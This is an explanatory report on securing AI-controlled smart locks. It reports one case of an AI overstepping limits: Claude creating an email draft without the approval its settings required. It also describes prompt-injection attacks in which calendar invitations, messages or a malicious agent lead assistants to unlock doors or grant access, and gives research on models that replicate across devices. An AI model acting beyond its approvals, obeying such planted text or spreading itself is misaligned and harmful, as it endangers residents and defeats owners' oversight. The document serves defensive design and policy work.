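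This would require a model to get into a device, run on it and organise the next copy. Zhou and Freeman tested parts of this process separately and extrapolated the rest. The table draws on their post and on two accounts of it, Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic warns of self-replicating AI worm threat that doesn't need data centers* and The Dispute Index's *Anthropic's self-replicating AI warning and its critics* (2026). Model sizes are in parameters, the adjustable numbers that make up a model.

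| Question | What they tested | What they extrapolated or left open |
|---|---|---|
| Can a small model set itself up on unfamiliar hardware? | A 9-billion-parameter model got a model running on 8 of 9 types of hardware | Many of these were computers or servers far more powerful than a TV box |
| Can cheap devices run a model? | 15 TV boxes, at about $55 each, ran a 26-billion-parameter model together | At that speed, setting up a new host would take an estimated 71 to 150 hours |
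| Can a model organise the copying? | GLM-5.2, with 744 billion parameters, reached all 8 emulated Android devices in 4 of 5 trials, and 7 in the other | A small model might match it by the end of 2026, if progress continues at its past rate |
| Can it break in? | Every emulated device had an open port that needed no login | How often it would get into real devices |

In the copying test, GLM-5.2 was far too big for the emulated devices, so it ran on a separate server and installed a much smaller model, Llama 3.1 8B, on each device instead of copying itself. No other open-weight model in the test, including those small enough to fit on the devices, completed the sequence without GLM-5.2's help.

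The forecast for the end of 2026 assumes that this gap will close soon. It relies on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which measures general ability. A model could score well on it and still make mistakes in a long series of copying steps. Zhou and Freeman call the date a rough estimate.

Speed is another limitation. The 15 boxes together produced 0.39 fragments of text a second, or about one fragment every two and a half seconds. Tom's Hardware calculates that infecting two million devices would take around 6,300 agent-years even at the fastest estimated setup time, which was for the smaller model. That sounds prohibitive, but the copies would all be working at once. If the number of infected devices doubled every three days from a first group of 15, it would reach

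15 × 2^17 ≈ 2 million

after 17 doublings, or 51 days. This is the best case for the worm. It assumes that no copy fails, nobody cleans up a device, and there are always more badly protected devices to find.

The outside experts disagreed mostly about how significant the results were. Gregory Kurtzer, who founded the Rocky Linux operating system, said the experiments involved no self-replication, hacking or agency. He is right about the hacking, because the port had no login to break, and largely right about the replication. He goes too far in saying there was no agency, because GLM-5.2 carried out a long task across several machines.

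Ciaran Martin, a former head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, saw a hint of "vendor exaggeration", according to Cyprus Mail's *Anthropic warns of AI models spreading across internet* (2026). Zhengxiong Li of the University of Colorado Denver found the results worrying despite the controlled conditions. Jessica Ji of Georgetown University said nobody yet knows how likely such a spread is.

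Michael Bailey of Georgia Tech, who has studied worms since the early 2000s, expects self-replicating models to arrive but thinks "self-replicating" is a misleading name for what Anthropic demonstrated. He told Engadget that a real system might put only a small coordinating program on most devices and take its instructions from elsewhere. He thinks AI would mainly reduce the work people do to adapt malware to each kind of device. Canal also takes the threat seriously, although he would have guessed the summer of 2027.

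Bailey's view seems the most useful for a homeowner because ordinary malware already does much of what the warning describes. Kimwolf, a botnet (a network of hijacked devices), infected more than two million devices at its peak. The cheap TV box in the lodger's room may already be a risk, even without an AI model on it.

A worm that spreads to gain computing power has little reason to open a front door, and a lock's processor is too small to be useful to it. But a hijacked TV box is on the home Wi-Fi, and that access was all a guest needed to take over the ismartgate garage controller. From the box, the worm could also search for a hub that still has its default password, and for the tokens stored on that hub.

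Most of the remedies are old. Bailey recommends installing updates, isolating devices from one another and using good passwords. In the example household, the owner could put the TV box on a guest network, away from the hub and the bridge, and throw out any device whose maker no longer issues updates. TechRadar's *AI model ‘self-replication’ is only months away, Anthropic says* lists automatic updates and a ban on default passwords (already in place in Britain) among Anthropic's suggestions. The article adds that an AI worm would be fairly easy to notice, because each new host might have to download several gigabytes.

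Anthropic also suggests that internet providers quarantine infected homes, as some did during an earlier botnet outbreak, by limiting them to a short list of approved sites until somebody cleans up the devices. This would slow a worm. But unless the list includes the lock maker's server, the quarantine could also cut off a lock that depends on it, and the lodger would then need a physical key to get in.

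## Permission checks that run outside the model

An external check is ordinary program code that runs between an AI model and a lock. It can test much more than the PIN in Google's procedure. Researchers have designed several kinds of these checks for AI agents.

### What the check needs to know

Suppose the cleaner asks the example household's assistant to open the door on a Wednesday. The model writes a tool call, and the software around the model turns it into a record like this:

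```
action:        unlock
device:        front door
minutes:       5
requester:     cleaner (signed in to her own account)
time:          Wednesday, 10:02
outside text:  none
```

The model supplies only the first three lines. Ordinary software must supply the rest, as it must supply the facts in a permission prompt. It takes the requester from the login, the time from a clock, and the last line from a log of the emails, invitations and other outside material the model has read during the task.

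The check compares the record with its rules, then allows the call, blocks it or refers it to a person. The cleaner's access covers only Tuesday mornings, so the check blocks this call. The model gets an error message and can tell the cleaner why the door is still locked.

A permission check outside the model works only if the model can't change the rules and has no other way to reach the lock. The check therefore has to hold the owner's token, which the model should never see. An attacker who fools the model can then only make requests. *Trustworthy Agentic AI Requires Deterministic Architectural Boundaries* (2026) describes a similar design, whose security does not depend on the model's ability to "notice" an attack.

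*Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents* (2026) divides the work among a planner that drafts actions, a gate that approves or rejects them, an executor that performs only approved ones, and an auditor that reviews the log on a schedule. In a house, the auditor could report to the owner that the assistant had tried to open the door six times overnight. The paper also cites a warning that this separation fails when agents can route approvals through one another. That could happen if the owner let a second AI assistant answer the first one's permission prompts.

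### Twenty-one proposals and five products

Michael and Roesner (2026), in *How Agents Ask for Permission*, compared 21 proposed systems that let individual users set permissions, along with five commercial agents. They looked at how the user specifies a rule, how the software derives its own version, and how it enforces that version. For the cleaner, the owner might write the rule as a sentence, an AI model might translate it (as in LACE), and a conventional program might check each call against the translation. In some of the systems, a second AI model judges each call instead, which brings back many of the weaknesses of a prompt rule.

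Of the 21 proposals, 12 kept the user's effort low, 11 based their rules on formal methods, and 12 had deterministic enforcement, which always gives the same answer for the same facts and rules. (The last group includes systems that ask the user to decide.) Michael and Roesner conclude that none fully combines all three. Their lists put FORGE in all three groups, so the conclusion may be slightly too harsh, or FORGE may fall short in a way the lists don't record. They consider AC4A and PRUDENTIA the closest. AC4A accepts rules in plain language but lacks a concrete formal basis, while PRUDENTIA interrupts the user a lot.

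None of the proposals came with a proof that its enforcement code was correct. In a shared house, it matters more that only six systems clearly let users change or withdraw a permission later, and that only one, GuardAgent, covers the case of a malicious user among several legitimate ones. An owner would need both protections if a lodger moved out on bad terms.

The commercial agents relied mostly on permission prompts, with an AI reviewer as the usual alternative. In the Claude chatbot, the researchers set email drafting to "Needs approval", but Claude created a draft without asking. They reproduced this at least three times and reported it to Anthropic in July 2026. An unapproved draft does little harm, but the same behaviour with an unlocking tool could let someone into the house.

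ChatGPT's agent mode, which controls a remote browser, offered no permission settings for that browser. If a lock maker lets customers open their doors from its website, an agent like this could presumably open them too. These products change quickly, and the researchers couldn't see how they make decisions internally.

### Rules about tools and their arguments

*Progent* (Shi, He et al., 2025) checks the name and arguments of every tool call against a list of rules. Rules that forbid a call take precedence over rules that allow it, and any call that no rule covers is blocked. An AI model writes the initial rules from the user's request, before reading any outside data, and may propose changes during the task.

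An attacker could try to influence those changes, so Progent compares the old and new rules with a solver. If A(P) is the set of calls that the current policy P allows, a new policy P′ takes effect automatically only when

A(P′) ⊆ A(P),

meaning that it allows nothing the old one didn't. Suppose the current rule lets the assistant unlock the front door for up to 15 minutes. Reducing this to five minutes needs no approval, but extending it to 30 minutes or adding the back door does. A fooled model can therefore request more authority but can't quietly give itself any. Progent can send such requests to a person, or be set to refuse or accept them all. Accepting them all would make the comparison pointless.

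Shi and colleagues tested Progent on AgentDojo, a benchmark in which agents do simulated banking, travel and office tasks while reading planted instructions. The share of successful attacks fell from 39.9% to 1.0%, and on another benchmark, ASB, from 70.3% to 3.9%. The initial rules alone reduced the AgentDojo rate to 2.5%. Only 6% of the later changes to the rules needed approval, so the owner wouldn't be constantly interrupted.

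Those figures come from Progent's designers. *SecureClaw* (2026), which presents a rival system, reports that out of 629 attacks, 20 more succeeded against Progent than against its own system. Progent's failure rate in this test was therefore at least 3.2%, which is worse than 1.0% but still low.

Fixed benchmarks can make a defence look stronger than it is, because real attackers change their wording when an attack fails. In *AutoDojo*, Ma, Li and colleagues (2026) had an AI model rewrite each attack repeatedly, telling it only whether earlier versions had worked. The classifier PIGuard had stopped every fixed attack on a GPT-4o-mini agent, but 28% of the rewritten attacks succeeded. Of the five defences that had almost completely stopped the fixed attacks on that agent, only Progent remained effective against the rewritten ones. This makes sense because rewording an email doesn't change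 which tools Progent's rules allow.

Attacks also succeeded much more often when the user didn't specify the action. A request to "deal with whatever is in my calendar", unlike "lock the back door", lets the calendar's contents determine what the assistant does. An owner can make the assistant safer by giving it more specific requests.

When Progent blocks a call, its default is to tell the agent to "try other tools or arguments" and continue. This is useful when an agent has entered the wrong email address, but at a locked door it encourages the agent to look for a way around the lock, such as using the hub's token. Progent can instead stop the agent or notify the user, which would suit a lock better.

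*Options, Not Clicks* (Li, Khabra and colleagues, 2026) presents ConLeash, a system designed to make "always allow" less dangerous. An AI model describes each call by where its data comes from, where the data goes, whether the data is sensitive, and whether the call reads, changes, deletes or runs something. A conventional program then checks whether the call falls within an earlier approval in all four respects. Permission to read one project folder would cover reading another file in that folder, but not reading the user's whole home directory or deleting the file.

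On 984 partly synthetic test sequences, ConLeash let 98.3% of harmless calls through without a prompt and caught 99.4% of the calls that needed a prompt or broke a rule. The researchers also replayed 50 real work sessions in which 291 calls went beyond what the user had approved. ConLeash caught 278 of them, while Claude Code's automatic mode caught six and an ordinary "always allow" setting caught none. The automatic mode checks for actions that are dangerous in themselves, rather than for calls that exceed the user's approval.

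In a study of 16 people, participants chose a limited "always allow" in 46.3% of their decisions with ConLeash. With an ordinary prompt, they chose the unlimited version in only 13.3% of decisions. Fifteen participants preferred ConLeash, and one had no preference. The sample is small, but people seem willing to set narrower permissions when given the option.

ConLeash would need some changes before it could control a door. Its rules can't express time limits, such as allowing entry only on Tuesday mornings. The AI model also took an average of 4.69 seconds to describe each call, compared with 8.2 milliseconds for the check. Five seconds is a long time to wait at a door, though the software could prepare descriptions of common requests in advance.

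### Planning before reading

CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues proposed in 2025, splits the work between two AI models. A "privileged" model sees only the user's request and turns it into a short program of tool calls. A "quarantined" model reads the emails and messages to extract the values the program needs, but it can't call any tools. Ordinary software runs the program, tracks where each value came from and checks each call against security rules.

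In *Taming Various Privilege Escalation in LLM-Based Agent Systems*, Ji, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested CaMeL by asking it to give the owner's daughter access to the front door, using the ID in a recent message. CaMeL planned to read the message and then grant access to that ID. Because CaMeL fixes the steps before reading the message, instructions in the message can't add a step, such as opening a window. But the attacker added a sentence to the message giving a different ID, and CaMeL granted access to that ID instead of the daughter's.

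The plan was therefore correct but included the wrong person. A rule against granting access to anyone whose ID came from an outside message could have prevented this, but it would also have blocked the owner's genuine request, so the owner would have had to enter the daughter's ID directly.

CaMeL resists attacks well in most tests, but its protections make it much less useful. In *SecureClaw*'s comparison, none of the 629 attacks on CaMeL succeeded, but it completed only 29 of 97 ordinary tasks, while Progent and SecureClaw each completed 59. The exact gap is uncertain because SecureClaw's designers ran the comparison and had to adapt the other systems.

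*The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) reports a similar trade-off. With its security rules on, CaMeL blocked every attack but lost much of its usefulness. With the rules off, 138 of 141 attacks in one category succeeded against one model. Separating CaMeL's two models is therefore not enough without rules about how the data may be used.

Some of the lost usefulness is easy to recover. The privileged model writes code to handle a tool's output before seeing any, so it needs to know its format in advance. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) found that adding these formats to the tool descriptions was necessary for reasonable performance. The paper calls this a modest, one-time job, and it should be easy in a house with three devices.

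A plan written in advance also can't use information that appears only during the task, and this limitation is harder to fix. *Twin Agent* (2026) describes designs that let the quarantined model send back a restricted summary, but a summary short enough to be safe often leaves out something the task needs. In the example household, the summary might contain only a time and a category, such as "10 am, tradesperson". This would keep hidden commands out, but a stranger could still invent the appointment.

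### Following information from one agent to another

Mandatory access control applies system-wide rules that individual programs can't override. Ji and colleagues use it in SEAgent, which controls each tool call according to where the information behind it has been.

SEAgent starts with labels. Each tool's labels include whether it acts on something local, external or physical, how sensitive the action is, and whether its output is trustworthy. The tool that unlocks a door gets the highest sensitivity rating because it directly affects people's safety. As the agents work, SEAgent draws a graph of which agents and tools have passed information to one another, then looks for forbidden paths. In simplified form, one of its rules is:

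```
deny when
    an unverified agent → any steps → a tool
    and the tool's sensitivity is not LOW
```

Ji and colleagues demonstrated this rule with a smart lock. A user installs a web-search agent from an outside source, and its hidden instructions make it send the smart-lock agent a request to unlock the front door before every search. The search agent has no access to the lock, but in an unprotected system the lock agent unlocked the door on its behalf, which is another example of Hardy's confused deputy. SEAgent blocked the unlocking because the path began with an unverified agent, even though the final call came from a trusted one.

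No attack on AgentDojo succeeded against SEAgent, while 39.1% succeeded against an unprotected agent. On another benchmark, the success rate of indirect injections meant to cause physical harm fell from 21.8% to zero. Ji and colleagues chose rules and labels suited to these kinds of attack, so these results are close to a best case.

SEAgent made agents only slightly less useful. On 214 ordinary tasks, it raised only two false alarms, both after an agent had read Wikipedia and then tried to record health data or register an appointment. Ji and colleagues suggest labelling Wikipedia as trusted, which would stop the false alarms but is questionable advice because almost anyone can edit Wikipedia. In a separate test with SEAgent's memory component switched on, average accuracy was 68.3%, compared with 73.0% for the unprotected agent.

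The memory component matters for delayed attacks, such as the calendar invitation whose hidden instructions were triggered when the user thanked Gemini. After each exchange, SEAgent clears both the agent's working text and the graph. If a later request needs something from an earlier exchange, SEAgent restores the text together with the record of where it came from, so a delayed instruction keeps its label.

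SEAgent allows any call that no rule covers, whereas Progent blocks it. Allowing these calls keeps more tasks running, but blocking them is safer for a lock if residents have another way in.

Few products offer labels of this kind. Wang and colleagues found that none of the 21 agent products they examined let users label the trustworthiness of data. They believe such labeling doesn't match how people think about information. In a house, the makers of the hub and the lock could assign the labels, so the owner would never have to see them.

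### A policy for the example household

The example household could combine these ideas in one short policy, which borrows Progent's default of blocking and SEAgent's record of outside text:

```
check(call):
    if call.action == "lock":
        allow

    if call.action == "unlock" and call.device == "front door":
        if call.outside_text:
            block
        if call.requester == "owner" and not call.verified:
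            ask the owner's phone
        if not call.verified:
            block
        if call.requester in ["owner", "lodger"]:
            allow
        if call.requester == "cleaner" and it is Tuesday, 09:00–12:00:
            allow

    block
```

The check stops as soon as it reaches "allow", "ask" or "block". A requester counts as verified after signing in on their own unlocked phone or entering their own PIN, so a voice alone isn't enough. The lodger's access has no time limit, and the owner shouldn't be able to add one during the tenancy. The last line blocks every other device command, so the owner would have to add rules for the boiler and the window. It also blocks the "arriving home" routine described earlier.

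A stranger sends a calendar invitation with hidden instructions to open the window and unlock the door, and the model makes both calls. The check blocks the window call because no rule allows it, and the door call because the log contains the stranger's invitation. The owner never sees a prompt, so they can't approve either call by mistake. The check also blocks a call to unlock the door based on a false entry that just says "plumber, 10 am". It would block the same call for a real plumber, so the owner would have to open the door from the lock's own app.

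**An overbroad token.** The owner's token can also open the shed and set new PINs. If the assistant tries either, the check blocks the call because no rule matches. This protects the owner from the assistant, but not from a thief who copies the token and sends commands directly to the lock maker's server. The owner should still ask for a narrower token if the lock maker offers one.

Suppose a visitor in the kitchen says "unlock the front door", and the smart speaker attributes the request to the owner's account. Nobody has entered a PIN, so the owner gets an approval request on their phone. The owner is busy and taps yes, as many of Yan's participants did with actions they hadn't asked for, and the door opens. The policy can't distinguish a careless yes from a considered one, but it limits the damage to one opening of one door.

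| Problem | Does the policy stop it? | What the result depends on |
|---|---|---|
| Poisoned calendar entry | Yes | The log has to record every piece of outside text the model reads |
| Overbroad token | Only when the assistant misuses it | Every command from the assistant has to go through the check |
| Mistaken approval | No, but it limits the damage | The prompt must not offer an "always" option |

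### Wrong rules, wrong labels and blocked requests

A permission check enforces a rule even when the rule is wrong. If the owner types 21:00 instead of 12:00, the cleaner can come in on Tuesday evenings and nothing will look wrong. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) makes this criticism of Progent, whose guarantees depend heavily on correct and complete rules. Having an AI model write the rules doesn't solve the problem. Wang and colleagues cite a test in which AI-written rules for a system called AgentSpec covered only 71% of the necessary constraints.

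One of SEAgent's rules, as printed in the paper, has "integrality" where the label is called "integrity". This is presumably a misprint, since the software blocked the attacks. But if the same mistake got into a working policy, the rule might never match, and SEAgent would then allow the call.

As with translated rules, the best protection is to keep the policy short and check sample results. The software should also reject any rule with a name it doesn't recognise. Blocking by default doesn't help if the owner accidentally deletes the line about outside text, so the samples should test that line too.

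Permission checks can fail when data is mislabeled, even if the rules are correct. *Agent Data Injection Attacks are Realistic Threats to AI Agents* (2026) reports a bug in CaMeL's software that let untrusted data lose its label and get past the security rules. A call sent to the wrong model can cause a similar failure. *LACUNA* (2026) notes that dividing work between trusted and untrusted models is only a convention until the software enforces it. In a house, the most dangerous labeling error is probably misidentifying the requester, since a visitor could get the lodger's rights.

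A house has few enough devices that somebody can check their labels by hand. Labels that change from call to call should come from logins and logs, and when two sources disagree, the software should use the stricter label, as ConLeash does for sensitive data. The household policy's label for outside text is deliberately crude. It marks the call if the model has read anything from outside during the task, without trying to work out which sentence influenced the model. This rule is harder to get wrong, but it blocks more requests that would have been useful.

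Those refusals could become annoying. If the lodger asks the assistant to read out an email and then, in the same conversation, to unlock the door, the check will block the unlocking even though the email had nothing to do with the door. An owner who gets tired of this might switch the check off entirely, as some people do with permission prompts.

The assistant could reduce the problem by starting a new task, with none of the earlier text, whenever a verified person directly asks it to unlock the door. The strictest rules should also apply only to the few actions that need them. For example, the assistant should still be able to dim a lamp after reading an email. For expected visitors, the owner could change "block" to "ask" and receive the detailed prompt described earlier. This would make it easier to let in real plumbers, but a fake one could also get in if the owner carelessly tapped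 to approve the request.

Permitted actions can also add up to something the owner would not permit. A rule that lets the assistant lower the heating by one degree at a time seems safe, but the assistant could do this 15 times on a January night. Checking tools and arguments one call at a time won't catch this, and the Progent paper says its system can't stop attacks that stay within the authority a task needs.

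A better rule would limit the result as well as each step, for example by refusing any change that would set the heating below 15 degrees. The policy could also require the front door to lock again within five minutes, however many requests had opened it. To protect information, ConLeash keeps a file's sensitive label after an agent compresses it, so the agent can't get round a ban on emailing the file by compressing it first.

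Permission checks cannot control some combinations of actions because part of the combination happens outside the software. For example, the check will correctly let the cleaner in on a Tuesday morning, and she can then unlatch the ground-floor window by hand.

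## Limits built into the lock, and what the law requires

If an attacker controls the assistant, the lock maker's server and the external check between them, and can send the lock any command those programs could send, only the limits that the lock itself enforces still apply.

### What a lock can refuse by itself

The strongest limit is to have no remote unlocking. The lock still accepts a remote command to lock and still reports its state, but it opens only for a key, a code or a phone at the door. An instruction hidden in a calendar invitation then can't open it, whatever the assistant does. However, an owner who is at work can no longer let in a plumber.

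This limit is easy to bypass. In one of the SmartThings attacks described earlier, the researchers set a new PIN instead of unlocking the door. If a lock rejects unlock commands from the server but accepts new PINs from it, a burglar can add a PIN and enter it at the door. Adding codes and changing the limits should therefore require someone to do something at the lock, such as press a button on the inside of the door.

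Software updates are harder to restrict, because an update can replace the program that enforces every other limit. The lock should install only updates that carry the maker's digital signature, and the maker should keep the signing key off the server that sends them out. An attacker who takes over that server could then delay updates but couldn't get the lock to install a forged one.

An owner who wants remote unlocking can require a second proof at the door. The remote command then only makes the lock ready for, say, two minutes, during which the person outside has to enter a code or tap a registered phone. A stranger who has fooled the assistant still can't open the door without one of these. The lock has to check this proof itself, because an attacker who controls the server can skip any check that runs there.

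Limits on the rate of attempts mainly protect codes. Suppose a keypad accepts three wrong codes and then stops responding for five minutes. Ignoring the time it takes to type, someone could make about 6,000 guesses in a week, enough to try 60% of all four-digit codes. If the wait doubles after every three wrong codes, the total waiting time after k lockouts is

5 + 10 + 20 + … = 5(2^k − 1) minutes.

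The eleventh lockout ends after 10,235 minutes, just over a week. The attacker therefore gets only 33 guesses in the first week, a 0.33% chance of finding a particular code. But anyone can disable the keypad for hours by entering wrong codes, so residents need a key or phone that works while the keypad is off.

Limiting the number of openings is much less useful, since a burglar needs only one. Limiting the hours helps more. For example, the lock could refuse remote unlocking between eleven at night and seven in the morning, while the lodger's own key still works. But the lock then needs a clock that the server can't change freely, or the attacker could get around the limit by setting the clock to a daytime hour.

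Keys that expire limit the damage when a lock misses a revocation. If they last 24 hours and the lock checks the expiry date itself, a removed guest keeps access for 12 hours on average, assuming the removal comes at a random moment. But if the lock maker's server issues the keys, an attacker who controls it can issue new ones. Short-lived keys protect against this only if something other than the server signs them, such as the owner's phone.

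Automatic relocking limits how long a mistake lasts. If the assistant wrongly unlocks the door at 10 a.m. and the owner comes home at 6 p.m., the door stays unlocked for eight hours. With relocking after five minutes, it is unlocked for about 1% of that time. The lock needs a sensor to detect that the door is shut, or the bolt may come out while the door is open. Relocking can also shut out a resident who has gone to empty the bin.

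Finally, the lock can keep its own record of each opening, with the time, the credential and whether the command came from the keypad, a phone or the network. If the server's log is missing or false, this record can show the owner what happened, though it doesn't stop anyone from getting in. Remote commands shouldn't be able to erase it. Because the record also tracks the lodger's movements, the lock should delete old entries after a few weeks.

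Locks can already enforce some limits themselves. Matter's door lock specification includes settings for the number of wrong codes allowed, the time before the door relocks and weekly access schedules, but these are optional, so individual products may leave them out.

### When the power fails

A fail-safe lock unlocks when it loses power, and a fail-secure lock stays locked. An electromagnet that holds a door shut is fail-safe, because it needs current to hold. Many electric strikes, which release the latch from the door frame, are fail-secure. Battery-powered home locks often fit neither description, because a motor moves the bolt, and the bolt stays where it was when the battery dies.

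The name "fail-safe" can mislead. A fail-safe lock may hold the door shut while the hall fills with smoke, because a fire doesn't necessarily cut the power, and a backup battery can keep the magnet on for hours after the mains has failed. It also lets in any burglar who can switch off the electricity. A fail-secure lock keeps the burglar out, but it traps people unless the inside handle works without power.

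People must be able to get out whichever type of lock the owner bought. The International Fire Code, a model code that many American states and cities adopt, requires exit doors to open readily from the inside without a key or any special knowledge or effort. In small dwellings such as flats, it permits a deadbolt or chain that people can open from the inside without a key or tool. Detached houses in the US usually come under a separate residential code with a similar rule for the main exit door.

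In some kinds of building, the code allows a sensor to release an electrically locked exit door when somebody approaches it from inside. The door must also unlock if the lock or the sensor loses power. A button beside the door must cut the lock's power directly, independently of the other electronics, and the door must then stay unlocked for at least 30 seconds. No assistant, server or external check can prevent that. The button works only with a fail-safe lock. A fail-secure lock stays locked when it loses power, so the usual solution is a handle that pulls back the latch mechanically.

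*Dr. Smart Home Smart-Locks Himself In*, a blog post by the smart-home company 1Home, describes a man who was trapped by his own smart lock and has used an ordinary one ever since. To get out, he needed the right tool to release a small switch deep inside the mechanism. The story may be exaggerated, but a lock that takes a tool to open from inside would fail the fire code's rule about tools.

### Troy Hunt's laundry door

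Troy Hunt, an Australian security researcher who runs the data-breach service Have I Been Pwned, came home from Paris at eleven one night in July 2026 to find the batteries in his smart lock dead. He recounts in *Weekly Update 512* that holding a 9-volt battery to the terminals was supposed to revive the lock, but it failed. The family had keys to other doors, but had become complacent and left none within reach. A locksmith got in through an ordinary lock on another door "in an alarmingly short time". An attacker could presumably have done the same, so the security of the house also depended on that ordinary lock.

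*Weekly Update 518* (Hunt, 2026) describes a new design that uses equipment from the network company Ubiquiti and follows four principles: mains power, a fail-secure lock, local control, and a manual override for getting out in a fire. Hunt is trying it on the laundry door before extending it to the rest of the house. The post is short and the tests have hardly begun, so the consequences below follow from the principles and are not his findings.

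In a power cut, the door stays locked and the override still lets people out, but Hunt could be locked out again if he isn't home. Mains power removes the flat battery that caused the July lockout, but a reader on the outside of the door needs electricity too. A backup battery for the system would cover a short power cut. For a long one, he needs an old-fashioned key, which was the third lesson from July but isn't on his August list.

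An internet outage should make little difference at the door, because equipment in the house decides who may enter. Hunt says he prefers local control because it avoids the delay of a distant server, but it also keeps the door working when that server is down. Owners can get this benefit without Hunt's equipment, since Home Assistant (2025) certifies Nuki's locks for use through Matter without a cloud connection. Revocation is again delayed, however, because an owner who is away during the outage can't remove anybody until the connection returns. Local control also doesn't stop a hijacked device on the home Wi-Fi.

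In a fire, whether people can get out may depend on how the override works. A mechanical handle opens the door even if the system has burned or crashed, but an exit button that relies on the system to release the lock could fail when the system does. Fire crews outside have no such handle and may have to force the door, which is a reasonable tradeoff for keeping burglars out during power cuts.

A stolen phone is the hardest case to assess, since Hunt says he still wants to test his assumptions about how people will get in. If a phone opens the door, local control won't stop a thief who has it. Requiring a fingerprint or code for each opening would, as with Google's home key. Without that requirement, the owner has to remove the phone from the system before the thief reaches the house, which could be difficult without the phone. The owner also needs another way in.

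Hunt mentions another unresolved problem, which is that the door can't be both closed and unlocked. Many families want a laundry door to be closed but unlocked during the day, so that somebody can hang out the washing and come back in. If the door locks every time it closes, that person needs a credential. Some people would soon prop the door open, which defeats all four principles.

### Who a second proof shuts out

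Someone with a tremor may find a keypad difficult, a blind resident may not be able to use a touchscreen, and a person with dementia may forget the code. Residents who can't easily use a second proof are often those who benefit most from opening the door by voice or having a relative open it remotely. A single compulsory method would keep these residents out as well as burglars.

The lock could instead let each resident choose among several kinds of proof, such as a wristband that the resident only has to hold near the door. It should also require a second proof only for remote commands. A resident who uses a physical key has already provided good evidence, and asking for a code as well would mostly cause lockouts.

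Paramedics have no registered phone, so a household likely to need them could leave a key with a neighbour, or in a key safe whose code the care service holds. The code could leak, but this arrangement works in a power cut and doesn't weaken the rules for the assistant.

### What makers have to do

The maker chooses most of these limits, so it matters what the law requires. The European Union's *Cyber Resilience Act* (2024) covers nearly all products with digital parts, including software. Britain's rules, *The Product Security and Telecommunications Infrastructure (Security Requirements for Relevant Connectable Products) Regulations* (2023), are narrower. The United States has no equivalent national law for home locks, but its communications regulator, the FCC, is setting up a voluntary label called the Cyber Trust Mark.

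| | EU Cyber Resilience Act | UK regulations | US Cyber Trust Mark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Status | In force since December 2024; reporting duties apply from 11 September 2026 and most others from 11 December 2027 | Apply since 29 April 2024 | Voluntary; the goal is labels on products in 2027 |
| Passwords | No separate password rule, but secure default settings and protection against unauthorised access | Unique to each product or chosen by the user | Strong, unique default passwords expected; details not final |
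| Updates | Free security updates, normally for at least five years | The maker must publish an end date, but can choose it | The label's QR code leads to the support period |
| Flaw reporting | A contact for reports; the maker must warn authorities within 24 hours of learning that attackers are using a flaw | A public contact, and a statement of when the reporter will get replies | Details not final |
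| Control by AI agents | No specific rule | No specific rule | No specific rule so far |

The EU law is the most demanding. Its basic requirements, reprinted in Danish Standards' *Essential Cybersecurity Requirements* (2025), bar products with known exploitable vulnerabilities and require secure default settings. Where it makes sense for the product, security updates must install automatically unless the user opts out. Makers must also limit the damage from an incident and let the product record relevant activity, which comes close to requiring the local record described above.

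The Act lists smart door locks as "important" products, which face stricter assessment. A maker can assess its own lock only if it fully follows recognised standards. Otherwise, an outside body must assess it. The law also counts the maker's server as part of the product if the product needs it to work. A server that let any customer open every other customer's door, as DJI's server let Azdoufal reach other people's vacuums, would clearly break the rules.

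A lock that went on sale before 11 December 2027 is exempt from most of these requirements unless the maker later changes it substantially, but the reporting duties also cover older products. After the 24-hour warning, the maker must send the authorities a fuller notice within 72 hours and a final report within 14 days of having a fix.

Britain's rules have applied for longer but require much less. Passwords can't follow a simple sequence or be based on public information, and a maker can't derive one from the serial number without proper encryption. An owner may still choose a weak one. The password rule excludes cryptographic keys and the keys that programs use to connect to each other, so it probably doesn't cover the tokens that an assistant or hub holds. A maker can choose a short update period but can't shorten it after publishing it. The maker must also say when it will reply to someone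 who reports a flaw, but the regulations set no deadline for fixing it. A lock maker could meet all three duties while running a server that never checks which doors a customer owns.

According to Broadband Breakfast's *FCC Looking for New Cyber Trust Mark Administrator* (2026), the FCC paused the American labelling programme in June 2025 over its lead administrator's ties to China. That company, UL Solutions, withdrew in December, and the FCC chose the ioXt Alliance to replace it in April 2026. Geller (2026) reports in *FCC to propose regulations for Cyber Trust Mark IoT labeling program* that the FCC scheduled a notice for 23 November asking for comments on the label's design, renewals, complaints and checks on products already in shops.

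That notice doesn't settle what a product must do to earn the label. Legal 500's *FCC Moves To Implement IoT Labeling Cyber Trust Mark Program* (2026), an article by the law firm Wiley, explains that ioXt released proposed technical standards on 26 October and that the FCC will ask for comments on them separately. HSToday's *FCC Adopts Voluntary ‘Cyber Trust Mark’ Labeling Rule for IoT Devices* quotes an earlier White House description that included strong default passwords, updates and the ability to detect incidents. The FCC has also proposed that makers renew each product's label every three years. Regular renewal would suit locks, because they stay in use long after their makers stop supporting them.

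### The assistant falls between the rules

None of the three sets a limit on what an AI agent may do with a lock. They are mainly about outsiders getting in, whereas a fooled assistant uses a token the owner gave it, so the access looks authorised to the lock maker.

This gap is fairly explicit in the American programme, which defines a product to include the maker's own app and server but exclude other companies' components that the maker doesn't control. A lock could therefore carry the label even if the owner uses another company's assistant that opens it for anyone who sends a calendar invitation.

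The EU law at least covers the assistant as a product, because its list of important products includes general-purpose virtual assistants for smart homes. The Act defines an exploitable vulnerability as one that an adversary could use effectively in practice, and the weakness to hidden commands that the calendar attack on Gemini used seems to fit. If David C is right that this flaw may never have a complete fix, a strict reading could keep every such assistant off the market. Regulators will more likely accept measures that limit the damage, such as a confirmation or an external check. The Act doesn't say which measures are enough, and a maker could reasonably argue that a reminder in the model's instructions is enough.

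A narrow rule would be more useful for doors. It could require any lock that accepts remote commands to let the owner turn off remote unlocking at the lock itself, and to keep that setting whatever the server sends. Inspectors could test this in a few minutes without knowing anything about the AI model.
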